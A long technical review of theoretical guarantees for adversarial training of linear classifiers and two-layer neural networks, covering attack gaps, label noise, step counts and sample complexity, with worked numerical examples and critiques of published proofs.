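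The idea comes from *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020), which considers a setting without an attacker. The paper also proves that convex losses can't do as well. On Gaussian inputs, flipping labels far from the origin is enough to raise the error of every convex loss's minimiser to at least a constant times OPT √log(1/OPT). The extra factor is only 2.1 at OPT = 1%, but it grows when extreme inputs are more common. For some heavy-tailed inputs the error is of order OPT^(2/3), which is 4.6% at the same OPT, ignoring constants.

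### The algorithm and its guarantee

Projected stochastic adversarial training starts from weights with ‖w‖_q = 1 and repeats four operations:

1. Draw a new example (x, y).
2. Compute the exact worst perturbation for the current weights.
3. Take a gradient step of size α on the loss at the perturbed input.
4. Move to the nearest weights with ‖w‖_q = 1.

No example is reused, so n = K and there is no sampling gap. For p ≥ 2, the theorem has two conditions, in which c stands for unspecified constants:

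- r ≤ c d^(3/(2p) − 3/4)
- the error of w* without an attack (its clean error) is at most c r d^(2/p − 1).

Then with probability at least 1 − τ, some iterate among the first

K = O( d^(3/2 − 1/p) ‖w₁ − w*‖₂² / (τ² r⁴) )

has robust error

O( d^(1/4 − 1/(2p)) ‖w*‖₂^(1/2) OPT ).

For ℓ2 attacks, the conditions and the error no longer contain powers of d, and the robust error is O(OPT). Training takes about d/(τ²r⁴) steps, or 3 billion for d = 3,072 and r = τ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

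For ℓ∞ attacks, the factor in front of OPT is 1 if the weight in w* is spread evenly across coordinates and d^(1/4) if it is all on one coordinate. The conditions are much stricter. With d = 3,072, τ = 0.1 and every constant set to 1, r can be at most 0.0024 and fewer than one label in a million can be wrong. With the same values, training at that radius takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ steps if w₁ starts at distance 1 from w*.

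### Why the angle shrinks to about r

Consider an ℓ2 attack, and let θ be the angle between w and w*. The normalised score doesn't depend on the length of w, so every gradient step is perpendicular to w and can only turn it. The proof shows that on average the steps turn w towards w*.

Only inputs in a band of width about r around the boundary of w have much influence. The band holds a share of the data proportional to r, and each example in it has a slope of about 1/r, so their total influence doesn't depend on r. When θ is much larger than r, the boundary of w* cuts steeply across the band, and the labels there show which way to turn. For Gaussian inputs with correct labels, the pull towards w* is exactly

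(sin θ/π) ∫ e^(−|u − 1|) e^(−u²r²/(2 sin²θ)) du.

This is about 0.64 sin θ while θ is much larger than r, and about 0.29 sin²θ/r once θ is much smaller.

Wrong labels pull w the other way, but they also have an effect only inside the band. If the fraction of wrong labels is small enough relative to r, they can't cancel the pull, which is why the theorem assumes a limit on the clean error. So w keeps turning until θ is of order r. At that point the pull is also of order r, while the squared length of a random gradient can be as large as 16d/r². Choosing the step size to balance the two gives the d/r⁴ in the step count.

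The attacker defeats the resulting classifier ŵ only where ŵ is already wrong or where |ŵ·x| ≤ r. The second event has probability of order r. The clean error of ŵ is at most that of w* plus the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. That share is of order θ, and therefore also of order r. Since OPT is at least a constant times r, the robust error of ŵ is O(OPT).

The printed proof has two weak points. First, it treats any density with variance 1 in every direction as rotationally symmetric, which is true of Gaussians but not of log-concave densities in general. This is probably repairable, because the analysis without an attacker doesn't depend on the symmetry. Second, for ℓ∞ attacks, it relies on the claim that a step perpendicular to w always ends outside the ℓ1 ball. But a perpendicular step from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.82, 0.12) ends inside it, and moving back out to ‖w‖₁ =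 1 might then increase the distance to w*. The ℓ∞ rate therefore needs a further argument.

### What the constants allow

At OPT = 1%, the constants make the new bound worse than the old one, even though the new rate is ten times smaller (1%, compared with 10% for √OPT). For Gaussian inputs, the proof brings θ down only to about 117r, which gives no guarantee unless r is below about 0.0043. At that threshold, OPT is 0.34% and the bound on the robust error is about 17%, so there is no guarantee at OPT = 1%. The proof also requires a clean error below about 0.00000016r.

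The method itself is probably much better than that. For Gaussian inputs and a small radius, one can calculate the most damaging placement of wrong labels. Even with that placement, while θ is much larger than r, a total share of about r/2 of the labels must be wrong to cancel the pull.

The limit on clean error also means that OPT is proportional to r, so the theorem doesn't cover data where wrong labels account for most of OPT. This looks fixable for ℓ2 attacks by setting σ to a large multiple of OPT instead of r, since the proof only needs σ to be at least r and large compared with the clean error.

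A more basic objection to the ℓ2 result is that training without an attack achieves the same rate. For log-concave inputs with unit variance, at most a fraction 2r of the data lies within distance r of any linear boundary. A linear classifier with clean error O(OPT) therefore has robust error O(OPT) + 2r, which is again O(OPT). The method of Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, which trains without an attack, finds such a classifier, up to an additional error of ε, from about d/ε⁴ examples. So for this kind of data, the theorem shows that adversarial training does not worsen the rate, but it does not show an improvement.

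The shortcut is weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. If w* uses only one of 3,072 coordinates, tilting it by 0.1 radians equally toward all the others barely changes its predictions, but raises ‖w‖₁ from 1 to about 6.5 without changing its ℓ2 length. An attacker then needs less than a sixth of the radius to lower the score by the same amount.

### Random flips and other kinds of perturbation

If labels flip independently with a known probability η, even a convex loss can level off when averaged over the flips. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* constructs such a loss for inputs with ‖x‖_p ≤ 1 and |w*·x| > γ. The loss falls with slope (1 − λ)/γ up to a score of γ and with slope λ/γ above that, where λ is slightly larger than η.

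If w classifies an input correctly with a large score, a correct label pulls the score up with strength λ and a wrong label pulls it down with strength 1 − λ. The label is wrong with probability η, so the net pull is λ − η, which is almost zero. For an input far on the wrong side, the net pull is 1 − η − λ. With η = 10%, γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the two net pulls are 0.004 and 0.80.

A gradient method adapted to the ℓq norm then finds, in polynomial time, a linear classifier with robust error at most η + ε at radius γ/2, or at any other fixed fraction of γ. OPT equals η here, so this error is nearly the best possible. The method never perturbs an input, so it isn't adversarial training.

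The same paper studies which perturbation sets allow efficient learning when some linear classifier is robustly correct on every example. A separation oracle is sufficient. This is a fast procedure that takes a point and either confirms that the attacker can reach it or returns a hyperplane separating it from all the points the attacker can reach. The learner can use the oracle to search for an attack that defeats a candidate w. Each successful attack rules out half of weight space, and the ellipsoid method uses these cuts to find a robust classifier. The oracle is also close to necessary, since a fast method for computing the robust error of linear classifiers on single examples can be used to build an approximate one.

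The running time grows with the number of bits needed to write down the data. Even without an attacker, removing this dependence would require a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the bit length. Such an algorithm would also be enough for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, because finding a robust separator against them is a linear program.

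### The price of arbitrary noise

With no assumptions about the inputs or the noise, no efficient algorithm is likely to get within ε of OPT. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) relaxes this goal in two ways. The learner's error may be as high as (1 + a) OPT + ε for some small a, and it is measured under attacks of radius (1 − ν)γ, while OPT is measured under attacks of radius γ.

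Their algorithm guesses which examples have correct labels. It repeatedly gives a perceptron-like learner a random example that the current classifier gets robustly wrong. As long as the classifier's error exceeds (1 + a) OPT, the best classifier gets that example right with probability at least a/2. If every guess is correct, the learner succeeds after at most M updates, where M is its mistake bound. The algorithm also flips a coin each round to decide whether to stop, so each attempt succeeds with probability at least (a/4)^(M+1). It therefore makes many attempts and keeps the best result.

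This guarantee is far from practical. The perceptron bound for separable data gave M = 144 for a margin of 0.3 and an attack of radius 0.2. With that M and a = 0.1, the guarantee requires about 10²³² attempts.

For fixed a and ν, the running time is 2^(O(1/γ²)) times a polynomial in d for any fixed finite p ≥ 2, but d^(O(1/γ²)) for ℓ∞. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that proper learners cannot avoid the larger exponent of d for ℓ∞ when ν is small, assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states, roughly, that even approximately solving the satisfiability problem 3SAT takes exponential time. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), by the same three authors, had given nearly matching upper and lower bounds for ℓ2 but left the complexity of improper learning open.

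Adversarial training with a convex loss runs in polynomial time on data with a hard margin, but its error bound is OPT/(νγ₀) up to logarithmic factors, rather than 1.1 OPT. The hardness results suggest that this weaker bound is a tradeoff for the polynomial running time.

### Newer algorithms for log-concave inputs

With assumptions about the inputs, an algorithm can approach the lowest clean error of any linear classifier. For log-concave inputs with light tails, Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm produces a classifier whose clean error is within O(ε) of that minimum. At most a share O(r + ε) of inputs lie within ℓ2 distance r of a change in prediction, so the robust error at radius r is at most the clean error plus this share.

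The method produces a nonlinear classifier without adversarial training. It fits a high-degree polynomial to the labels while limiting how often random noise in the input changes the prediction. It then divides the input space into four slabs and turns the polynomial into a classifier with a different threshold in each. Finally, it smooths the classifier by changing its prediction at any point where random noise would flip it too often.

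The running time is d raised to a power of about log²(1/ε)/ε². The theorem also requires ε ≥ d^(−1/7), which is 0.32 for 3,072 dimensions, so it guarantees almost nothing for image-sized inputs. Even at ε = 0.32, the running time is about 10⁴⁴ operations with every constant set to 1.

*Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) gives a newer algorithm for halfspaces with any offset. "Robust" in its title means robust to wrong labels, not to attacks on test inputs. Guarantees of this kind still hold under ℓ2 attacks if the algorithm returns a halfspace, with at most 2r added to the error.

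## Two-layer networks trained with a real attack

Unlike linear classifiers, neural networks have no formula for the worst perturbation, so training must use a search that may miss it. Mianjy and Arora's analysis accounts for the number of steps in both the search and the training, unlike earlier theorems for wide networks, such as that of Gao and colleagues.

The network has one hidden layer of m units:

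f(x) = (s/√m) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x), with σ(z) = max(z, αz).

Each a_j is a fixed random sign, and training changes only the weight vectors w_j. The activation σ is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a slope α between 0 and 1. The network is linear when α = 1. The number s sets the scale of the output and is 1 unless stated otherwise. The attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of at most r. ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm of the hidden weights.

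### Which loss the attacker should maximise

Minimising an upper bound on the error makes sense for the learner, because the error can't exceed the bound, but maximising it makes less sense for an attacker, because a perturbation can raise the bound without causing a mistake.

Mianjy and Arora give an example with three classes, in which the classifier simply outputs its input, (3, 2, 1), as the class scores. The attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.51 and the whole input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.7078. Subtracting 0.501 from the first score and adding 0.5 to the second is just enough to change the prediction to class 2. But the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy loss (the multi-class logistic loss) gives scores of about 2.490, 2.475 and 1.12, so the prediction is still class 1. This perturbation uses part of the allowed ℓ2 distance to raise the third score, which increases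 the loss but can't make class 3 the prediction.

The mismatch can be much larger. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives a ten-class example in which an attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers an output that is classified correctly to one that is misclassified. In the first output, the correct class has probability 0.11 and the others have about 0.10 each, so the prediction is right and the cross-entropy is 2.2. In the second, the correct class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51, so the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.71.

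Mianjy and Arora propose reflecting the loss about the origin for the attacker, while the learner keeps the ordinary loss:

ℓ_−(z) = −ℓ(−z) = −log(1 + e^z).

The reflected loss is a lower bound on the error count. With only two classes, it doesn't change which perturbation is best, because both losses fall as the correct-class score rises and so are highest at the same inputs. But at a correct-class score of 10, the slope of the ordinary logistic loss has magnitude 0.000045, compared with 0.99995 for the reflected loss. A gradient search on the ordinary loss therefore barely moves away from an input that the network classifies confidently, which is where the attacker has to lower the score the most.

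The reflected loss is always negative, so it is trivially a lower bound on the error count, and this property does not explain why it helps here. With more than two classes, maximising a lower bound can also miss a mistake. In the three-class example, the perturbation that maximises class 2's probability gives class 2 a score of 2.510, which is still below class 1's score of 2.519.

Robey and colleagues avoid the problem by maximising a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. They run a separate search for each wrong class and keep the best result. If each search were exact, this would find a mistake whenever one exists. For a network the searches aren't exact, so an attack gap remains even with the better objective.

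### How close projected gradient descent gets

A perturbed input x* is a β-effective attack if

y f(x*) ≤ −β‖W‖.

With its weights scaled to unit norm, the network is wrong at x* by a margin of at least β. The β-robust error is the probability that a new example has such an attack. At β = 0 it is the ordinary robust error, apart from ties.

Write p(z) = 1/(1 + e^z) for the magnitude of the logistic loss's slope. It is also the probability that a logistic model gives to the wrong label, so it is at least 1/2 whenever the prediction is wrong. Suppose β ≥ 2sr(1 − α) and a β-effective attack x* exists. The PGD theorem of Mianjy and Arora then covers T steps of size η ≤ 1/(s²‖W‖²) on the reflected loss. The best point x̂ that the search visits satisfies

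p(y f(x*)) ≤ 2 p(y f(x̂)) + 4r²/(ηT).

This doesn't guarantee that PGD finds a mistake. If x* is only just effective, the left side is about 1/2, so p at x̂ may be as low as 1/4 even after unlimited steps. The correct-class score is then 1.1, and the network still classifies x̂ correctly. An intermediate inequality in the proof is a little sharper and does guarantee a mistake, given enough steps, once the score at x* is below −1.76. The weaker guarantee is enough for training, because if p is tiny at the points PGD finds, no β-effective attack can exist.

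The proof compares the network with a linear function. A leaky ReLU network without offsets is linear wherever no hidden unit changes sign, so at each step one can replace f by the linear function that matches it at the current point x_t. For that function, the usual analysis of gradient steps on a concave objective applies. But the linear function may give x* a different score from the network's. Only units with opposite signs at x_t and x* contribute to the difference, which is at most

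s(1 − α)‖W‖ ‖x* − x_t‖.

If the distance is at most r, the condition on β keeps this below half of β‖W‖, so the linear function still misclassifies x* by at least half the original margin.

The printed proof uses r as the maximum distance between two points in a ball of radius r, but they can be 2r apart. Correcting this does not require doubling the lower limit on β, because the search starts at x, which is within r of x*, and each step brings it closer to x* until it has reached a point that satisfies the theorem.

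### Counting the training steps

Each training step draws a fresh example, runs PGD on it, and takes one gradient step on the ordinary logistic loss at the perturbed input. The data must satisfy ‖x‖₂ ≤ R, and some unit vector v* must have y v*·x ≥ γ for every example, with γ > r. Let ω be the norm of the starting weights. Then among the first

K = 64(R + r)² (1 + ωγαsε) / ((γ − r)² α² ε²)

iterates, at least one has an expected β-robust error of at most 2ε, provided that β ≥ 2sr(1 − α) and every PGD run has at least 8r²/(ηε) steps. The width m doesn't appear, and the weights may start anywhere within the norm ω.

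The proof follows the perceptron argument for separable data. Build a reference network V of unit norm by giving hidden unit j the weights a_j v*/√m. Every allowed perturbation leaves y v*·x′ at γ − r or more, and the activation's slope is never below α. With a training step size of η_tr, each step therefore raises the inner product of W and V by at least

η_tr αs(γ − r) p_k,

where p_k is the value of p at the perturbed example. Meanwhile ‖W‖² grows by at most 3η_tr per step. As in the perceptron proof, the inner product can't exceed ‖W‖, so the average of p_k has to fall, at a rate of about 1/√K.

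This part of the proof works for any perturbations of size up to r, including none. The attack matters only in the step that turns a small average of p into a bound on error.

For that, define q as the value of p at the worst perturbation if the example has a β-effective attack, and as zero if it doesn't. This is the truncated loss derivative. The truncation is needed because the PGD theorem covers only examples that have an effective attack. Since q is at least 1/2 on those examples, Markov's inequality bounds the β-robust error by twice the average of q. Applying the PGD theorem to q gives

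β-robust error ≤ 4 × (average of p at the points PGD finds) + 8r²/(ηT).

The training steps reduce the first term to ε, and the PGD steps reduce the second to ε. Because every example is new, there is no separate sampling gap.

### The linear case in numbers

At α = 1 the lower limit on β is zero and the theorem covers the full robust error. With ω = 1/γ, Mianjy and Arora simplify the count to 128(R + r)²/((γ − r)²ε²). For R = 1, γ = 0.2, r = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 this is

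128 × 1.21 / (0.01 × 0.0025) ≈ 6.2 million steps,

each on a fresh example, for an expected robust error of at most 10%. As r approaches γ the count blows up. At r = 0.19 it is 725 million.

This bound on the number of steps is loose. The same argument needs only 194,000 steps with the exact worst perturbation and zero starting weights. The adversarial perceptron makes at most 121 updates on such data, however many examples it sees, so a randomly chosen iterate from its first 1,210 steps has an expected robust error of at most 10%.

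Each training example also requires a PGD run of 8r²‖W‖²/ε steps, or 1.6‖W‖² here. If ‖W‖ stayed at 10, that would be 160 steps per example and about a billion in total. But the proof only guarantees that ‖W‖² grows by no more than about 2.5 per training step, so in the worst case the last example could need 25 million PGD steps, and all the examples together about 7.6 × 10¹³. PGD steps use no new data, so the number of examples scales as 1/((γ − r)²ε²), while the worst-case number of PGD steps scales as 1/((γ − r)⁴ε⁵).

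The theorem also doesn't identify the good iterate. The proof bounds the average over all the iterates, so one chosen at random satisfies the same bound in expectation. But an expected error of 10% still allows a one-in-five chance of an error of 50%. To guard against that, one could run PGD on held-out examples for several random iterates and keep the one with the lowest average of p.

### What the margin β leaves out

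For a nonlinear network, the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that succeed by less than β, and β may be large. Moving an input by r changes the score by at most sr‖W‖. For weights of unit norm, the smallest β the theorem allows is 2(1 − α) times this maximum.

When α is 1/2 or less, β is therefore at least as large as the biggest change any attack can make. A correctly classified example then can't have a β-effective attack, so the β-robust error is no higher than the error without an attack. Training without perturbations gives the same guarantee in fewer steps. With α = 0.5, weights that start near zero and the other numbers as before, the perceptron argument guarantees 10% error after 160,000 steps of plain training, compared with 12.4 million steps under the adversarial theorem.

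So the theorem adds something new about adversarial training only when α is above 1/2, where the network is fairly close to linear. At α = 0.9, it rules out, on most examples, attacks that leave the network wrong by more than a fifth of the largest possible change. A typical leaky ReLU has a slope nearer 0.01, and the ordinary ReLU has a slope of zero, which makes the step count infinite.

A corollary appears to remove the limit by allowing any β > 0. It does so by choosing the output scale

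s = β/(2r(1 − α)).

A smaller β then comes with proportionally smaller scores. For unit-norm weights, the largest score that the norms permit is s(R + r), so the ratio of β to this score is always 2r(1 − α)/(R + r). With R = 1, r = 0.1 and α = 0.5 it is 9%, whether β is 0.1 or 0.0001. The corollary also raises the training step size by a factor of 1/s², which exactly cancels the change in scale. Apart from the size of the starting weights, it describes the same training run. (It also prints a fraction upside down. The number of PGD steps should be 2β²‖W‖²/((1 − α)²ε), which grows with ‖W‖.)

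Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover β = 0 for nonlinear networks, because an attack that barely flips the prediction may take arbitrarily long to find.

The assumption of linearly separable data is just as restrictive, since a linear classifier would be enough for such data, as they also point out. The result is best read as a proof that adversarial training still works on an easy problem when the network is nonlinear, even counting the computation needed to search for perturbations.

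The polynomial step count also depends on the target robustness radius being smaller than γ. Smorodinsky and colleagues found the slow 1/log k rate for approaching the largest possible margin, which is a harder goal.

### Experiments with the reflected loss

In 2023, Mianjy and Arora tested the reflected loss on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, which are almost linearly separable. They trained networks with 100 hidden ReLU units on 12,665 images and averaged over ten runs. For ℓ2 attacks of radius 2, the error rates on test images were:

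| Training | Error under ordinary PGD | Error under reflected PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.3% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary PGD | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Reflected PGD | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The first row shows a large attack gap. Under ordinary PGD alone, the undefended network would have seemed almost perfectly robust. The vanishing slope is the likely reason, because reflection made no visible difference to two other attacks that use only the sign of each gradient coordinate, not its size.

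Mianjy and Arora conclude from the second row that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack. That is fair for two digits, but in their CIFAR-10 experiments, stronger attacks in training gave much higher robust accuracy. They trained a residual network at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD. Training with two PGD steps gave a robust accuracy of 20%, four steps gave 34%, and sixteen gave 49%. The choice of loss hardly mattered. With sixteen steps, robust accuracy was 48.9% with the ordinary loss and 48.8% with the reflected loss, and the two differed by at most about 0.6 points at other radii and step counts.

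With ten classes, the attacker must also choose which wrong class to target. In these experiments the attacker always chose the most likely wrong class, which can be a poor choice. Suppose the three class scores are 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, the input is (1, 0) and the radius is 0.3. Class 2 is the runner-up, but no perturbation within the radius lifts its score above class 1's. Adding 0.3 to x₂ raises class 3's score to 3, while class 1's stays at 2.

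Robey and colleagues handle such cases by running a separate search for each incorrect class, which means nine searches per CIFAR-10 image. In their 2023 tests, a network trained with ordinary PGD correctly classified 46.7% of test images under ten steps of PGD and 43.6% under ten steps of their attack. On nine of the strongest public models of the time, their attack came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that requires much more computation.

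They also reported that training with their attack eliminated robust overfitting, which is the fall in robust test accuracy late in training. They attributed this overfitting to the mismatched loss. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, instead attribute it to the network memorising noise in examples that it can't learn robustly.

### The attack gap in other networks

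A general guarantee for trained networks is unlikely, because finding the exact worst perturbation to a ReLU network's input is NP-hard. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that small random changes to the weights don't remove this difficulty, so positive results have to assume more about the network.

Some newer theory avoids the search for a worst-case perturbation. Kumano studies linear transformers whose score is linear in the input to classify, so the dual-norm formula applies. Lee and Chung analyse a two-layer network with a cubic activation, but they assume an exact maximiser and let the attacker change only the part of the input that carries the signal.

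Other recent proofs do cover a gradient search, for networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that a single gradient step changes the prediction of a random convolutional network with probability at least 95%. The step's length is ‖x‖₂/√d up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the step is about a fiftieth of the image's norm for a 3,072-pixel image.

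Their argument needs three facts about the random network: its output is at most a in absolute value, its gradient has norm at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient for that distance moves the output by at least (2C/3)(2a/C) = 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. Adversarial training favours large outputs and small gradients, which work against the first two conditions, so the result may not hold after training. The proof also requires a smooth activation and a fixed number of layers.

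*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves convergence for a game in which two players each choose the input to their own random two-layer network. Gradient steps get within ε of equilibrium in about 1/ε rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the players can move their inputs any distance, so the bound doesn't apply to PGD inside a ball. The hidden layer must also be at least 256 times as wide as the input, which is about 786,000 units for a CIFAR-10 image.

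For a trained network, one can at least bound the gap on individual inputs, because the true worst score lies between a certificate's lower bound and the score PGD reaches. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) narrows this interval considerably for ℓ2 attacks, though certificates of its kind become loose at large radii. *E-Globe* (2026) uses a slower global search instead. On 100 CIFAR-10 images at radii of 0.01 and 0.03, it found that PGD's result often missed the optimum by more than 0.2. This is some reason to be cautious about the tightly clustered PGD losses that Mądry and colleagues reported, although a gap in the score affects the robust error only if PGD's score and the true worst score have opposite signs.

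Checks that take less computation can mislead. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) measures how well the search has converged by the largest increase in loss that the current gradient predicts within the ball. Suppose an input has a score of 10 and the score is linear around it, with a gradient of length 200. An attack of radius 0.1 can lower the score to −10. But before the search takes its first step, the predicted increase in logistic loss is only 0.0009, which looks like convergence.

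*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) quantifies the same weakness for smooth losses. T steps of PGD with step size η can raise the loss by at most η times the sum of the gradient lengths along the path, plus TLη²/2, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change. If the gradients on the path are tiny and the steps are small, the measured loss stays low even when a larger move would have reached a misclassified input.

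## Wide networks on arbitrary data with early stopping

Mianjy and Arora account for the computation a real attack requires, but their theorem only covers data that a linear classifier could separate. Li and Telgarsky prove that adversarial training of a wide two-layer network can approach the lowest robust loss of any classifier, for any data distribution and any amount of label noise. But they assume a perfect attack, and their theorem requires an enormous number of examples.

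### Why wide networks train like linear models

The network is

f(x) = (s/√m) Σ a_j max(0, w_j·x),

which is Mianjy and Arora's network of m hidden units with the ordinary ReLU in place of the leaky one. The trained weights w_j start as independent standard normal draws. A unit is active on an input x when w_j·x is positive. As long as no unit switches between active and inactive, the score is a linear function of the weights.

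In a very wide network, training can change the score a lot while hardly any units switch. Suppose m is a million, s = 1 and x has length 1. If every unit's weights move by 0.01 in the direction that changes the score most, the score changes by about 5. But a unit can switch only if w_j·x started within 0.01 of zero, and fewer than 1% of units start that close.

In this regime, the weights stay near their initialisation, so the network is nearly linear in them. The robust training loss is therefore nearly convex, and gradient descent works much as it does for linear classifiers. The network is still nonlinear in its input, so it can represent curved boundaries.

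### Low training loss, whatever the labels

The first theorems of this kind bound only the training loss. For ReLU networks with H trained hidden layers, Gao and colleagues prove that adversarial training brings this loss close to the best robust loss available near the starting weights. Getting within ε requires a width of about R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, where R limits how far the weights may move. With R = 1, H = 2, ε = 0.1 and the unstated constant set to 1, that is 660 billion units per layer.

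Their theorem doesn't show that the best loss nearby is small. For two-layer networks, they either assume that a robust classifier exists in the corresponding infinite-width model or prove it for one special activation at a width exponential in the input dimension d.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on d for ordinary ReLU networks. They assume that any two training inputs, even with the same label, are at least δ > 2r apart in ℓ2 distance, where all inputs have length 1. A robust fit to the data is then

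Σ y_i q(x_i·x),

where q is a polynomial that is close to 1 when x is near x_i and close to 0 when x is near any other training input. A low-degree q is enough if the inputs are well separated, and a network near its starting weights can imitate it.

The width is polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ), where γ = δ(δ − 2r). For n = 50,000, ε = 0.1 and r = 0.05, (n/ε)^(1/γ) is about 14,000 when δ = 1.22, which is typical of random high-dimensional inputs. It rises to 10⁹⁵ when the closest pair is 0.3 apart (δ = 0.3).

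Neither result bounds the error on new data, and neither could without a further assumption, because both hold for arbitrary labels on well-separated inputs. If the training labels were coin flips, the robust training loss could still get near zero, but the network would be wrong on half of all new examples. VC theory doesn't give a useful bound either, because Gao and colleagues prove that any class that can robustly fit every set of n well-separated examples has a VC dimension of at least order nd, far more than the number of examples.

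### Li and Telgarsky's theorem

Li and Telgarsky bound the population loss by limiting how far the weights travel. Inputs lie in the unit ball, and so do all their allowed perturbations. The labels may be noisy in any pattern. The attacker may use any norm, with r now standing for the greatest ℓ2 length of a perturbation. (If we divide 32 × 32 colour images by 55.4 to fit them into the unit ball, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 has r = 0.031.)

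At each step, an oracle supplies the exact worst perturbation of every training example, so the attack gap is zero by assumption. Finding that perturbation is NP-hard in general, and Li and Telgarsky leave open whether training with PGD would give a similar guarantee.

Choose a reference network with weights V, and a number B that is at least as large as 1, αs and the distance from V to the starting weights W₀. Gradient descent with step size α runs until the weights are more than 2B from W₀, or for K steps if that never happens. The output Ŵ is the iterate with the lowest robust training loss. If αs² ≤ 1, then with high probability

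L(Ŵ) ≤ L⁰(V)/(1 − αs²/2) + Õ( B²/(αK) + sB(d + √(rm))/√n + sB^(4/3) d^(1/3)/m^(1/6) ).

Here L⁰(V) is the population robust loss of V when the starting weights determine which units are active. The three error terms come from finite training, finite data and finite width.

### Training until the reference is matched

The optimisation argument again follows the squared distance to the reference:

‖W_(k+1) − V‖² ≤ ‖W_k − V‖² + 2α[ L_n^k(V) − L_n(W_k) ] + α²s² L_n(W_k).

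L_n^k(V) is the robust training loss of V when the current weights W_k determine which units are active. With this activation pattern fixed, the scores are linear in V and the loss is convex, just as for a linear classifier. The last term uses the fact that the slope of the logistic loss is never larger in magnitude than the loss.

Summing over the steps bounds the average robust training loss by roughly that of V, plus a multiple of (‖W₀ − V‖² − ‖W_T − V‖²)/(αT), where T is the step at which training stops. If training stops because the weights have moved more than 2B from W₀, they are now more than B from V. They started within B of V, so the extra term is negative and the average loss is roughly at most that of V. If the weights never move that far, then T = K and the extra term is at most of order B²/(αK).

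As with linear classifiers, the comparison with a reference is what lets the theorem handle noisy labels.

The width term is the error from treating the pattern of active units as fixed. A unit can switch between active and inactive on an input x only if its weights moved by more than some amount h, or if its starting value w_j·x was within h of zero. The total squared movement is of order B², so at most about B²/h² units can have moved that far, and about hm units started that close. With the best choice of h, the share of units that switch is about (B²/m)^(1/3). The score of V changes by at most sB times the square root of this share, which is sB^(4/3)/m^(1/6). The powers of d arise because this has to hold at every input the attacker might choose.

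### Why width enlarges the sampling gap

Without an attacker, the complexity of the linearised networks is at most sB/√n, with no dependence on width. With one, Li and Telgarsky split the worst-case score into the clean score and the change that the perturbation causes. For a linear classifier, this change is −r‖w‖_q on every example, which made its complexity easy to calculate. Here it differs from example to example, so they cover the whole space of weights, as in the bounds for deep networks. The result is

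R_adv ≤ (sB/√n) [ 1 + c(1 + √(m log(mn/c²))) ],

where c is approximately √(2r) for a small radius and a very wide network. The square root arises because a perturbation of length r switches a share of units proportional to r, and the effect on the score grows with the square root of that share.

At r = 0.1, m = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, the attack makes this bound about 157 times larger. Keeping the sampling gap small therefore requires a narrow network, but the linear approximation requires a wide one, so m has to grow more slowly than n.

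It is unclear whether this reflects real training. Li and Telgarsky cite results for linear regression in which more parameters hurt robustness, but also note that Mądry and colleagues found wider networks more robust.

(Two steps of the printed proof lose factors of d. The cover counts one weight per hidden unit instead of d, and the count of units an attacker can switch leaves out the length of their weight vectors, about √d. The two corollaries survive, because they treat d as fixed.)

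### Reaching the best robust loss for any distribution

To turn the theorem into a statement about L*, the lowest robust loss of any classifier, we need a good reference network close to W₀. Li and Telgarsky first prove that continuous classifiers can achieve robust loss arbitrarily close to L*. An infinitely wide network can approximate any continuous function if each input has an extra constant coordinate that acts as an offset. Such a network assigns a vector U(w) of length at most R to each possible starting weight vector w. Its score is the average of U(w)·x over the units that are active on x.

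The finite reference network copies this by setting

v_j = w_j + a_j U(w_j)/(s√m).

Its linearised score is the random starting score plus an average of U(w_j)·x over m sampled units, and its distance from W₀ is at most R/s. A small s makes the starting score negligible, but the weights must then move further from W₀. This strongly affects the rates, because B = R/s appears in every term.

For a target excess loss of order ε, their first corollary sets s to about ε, α to 1/ε and K to R²/ε². With a fixed attack radius, the width and sample size are then about

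m = R⁸/ε⁸ and n = rR¹⁰/ε¹⁰,

ignoring constants, logarithms and d. The number R depends on ε and on the data, and nothing limits how fast it grows as ε shrinks. If R is 10 instead of 1, the sample has to be ten billion times larger.

The second corollary sets s = n^(−1/6), α = n^(1/6), K = n and m = √n. For every distribution on the unit ball, the robust loss then converges to L* with probability one as n grows. With a suitable threshold on the score, the robust error also converges to the lowest value that any classifier can reach. The result assumes no margin and places no limit on the noise. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) had proved the corresponding result without an attacker.

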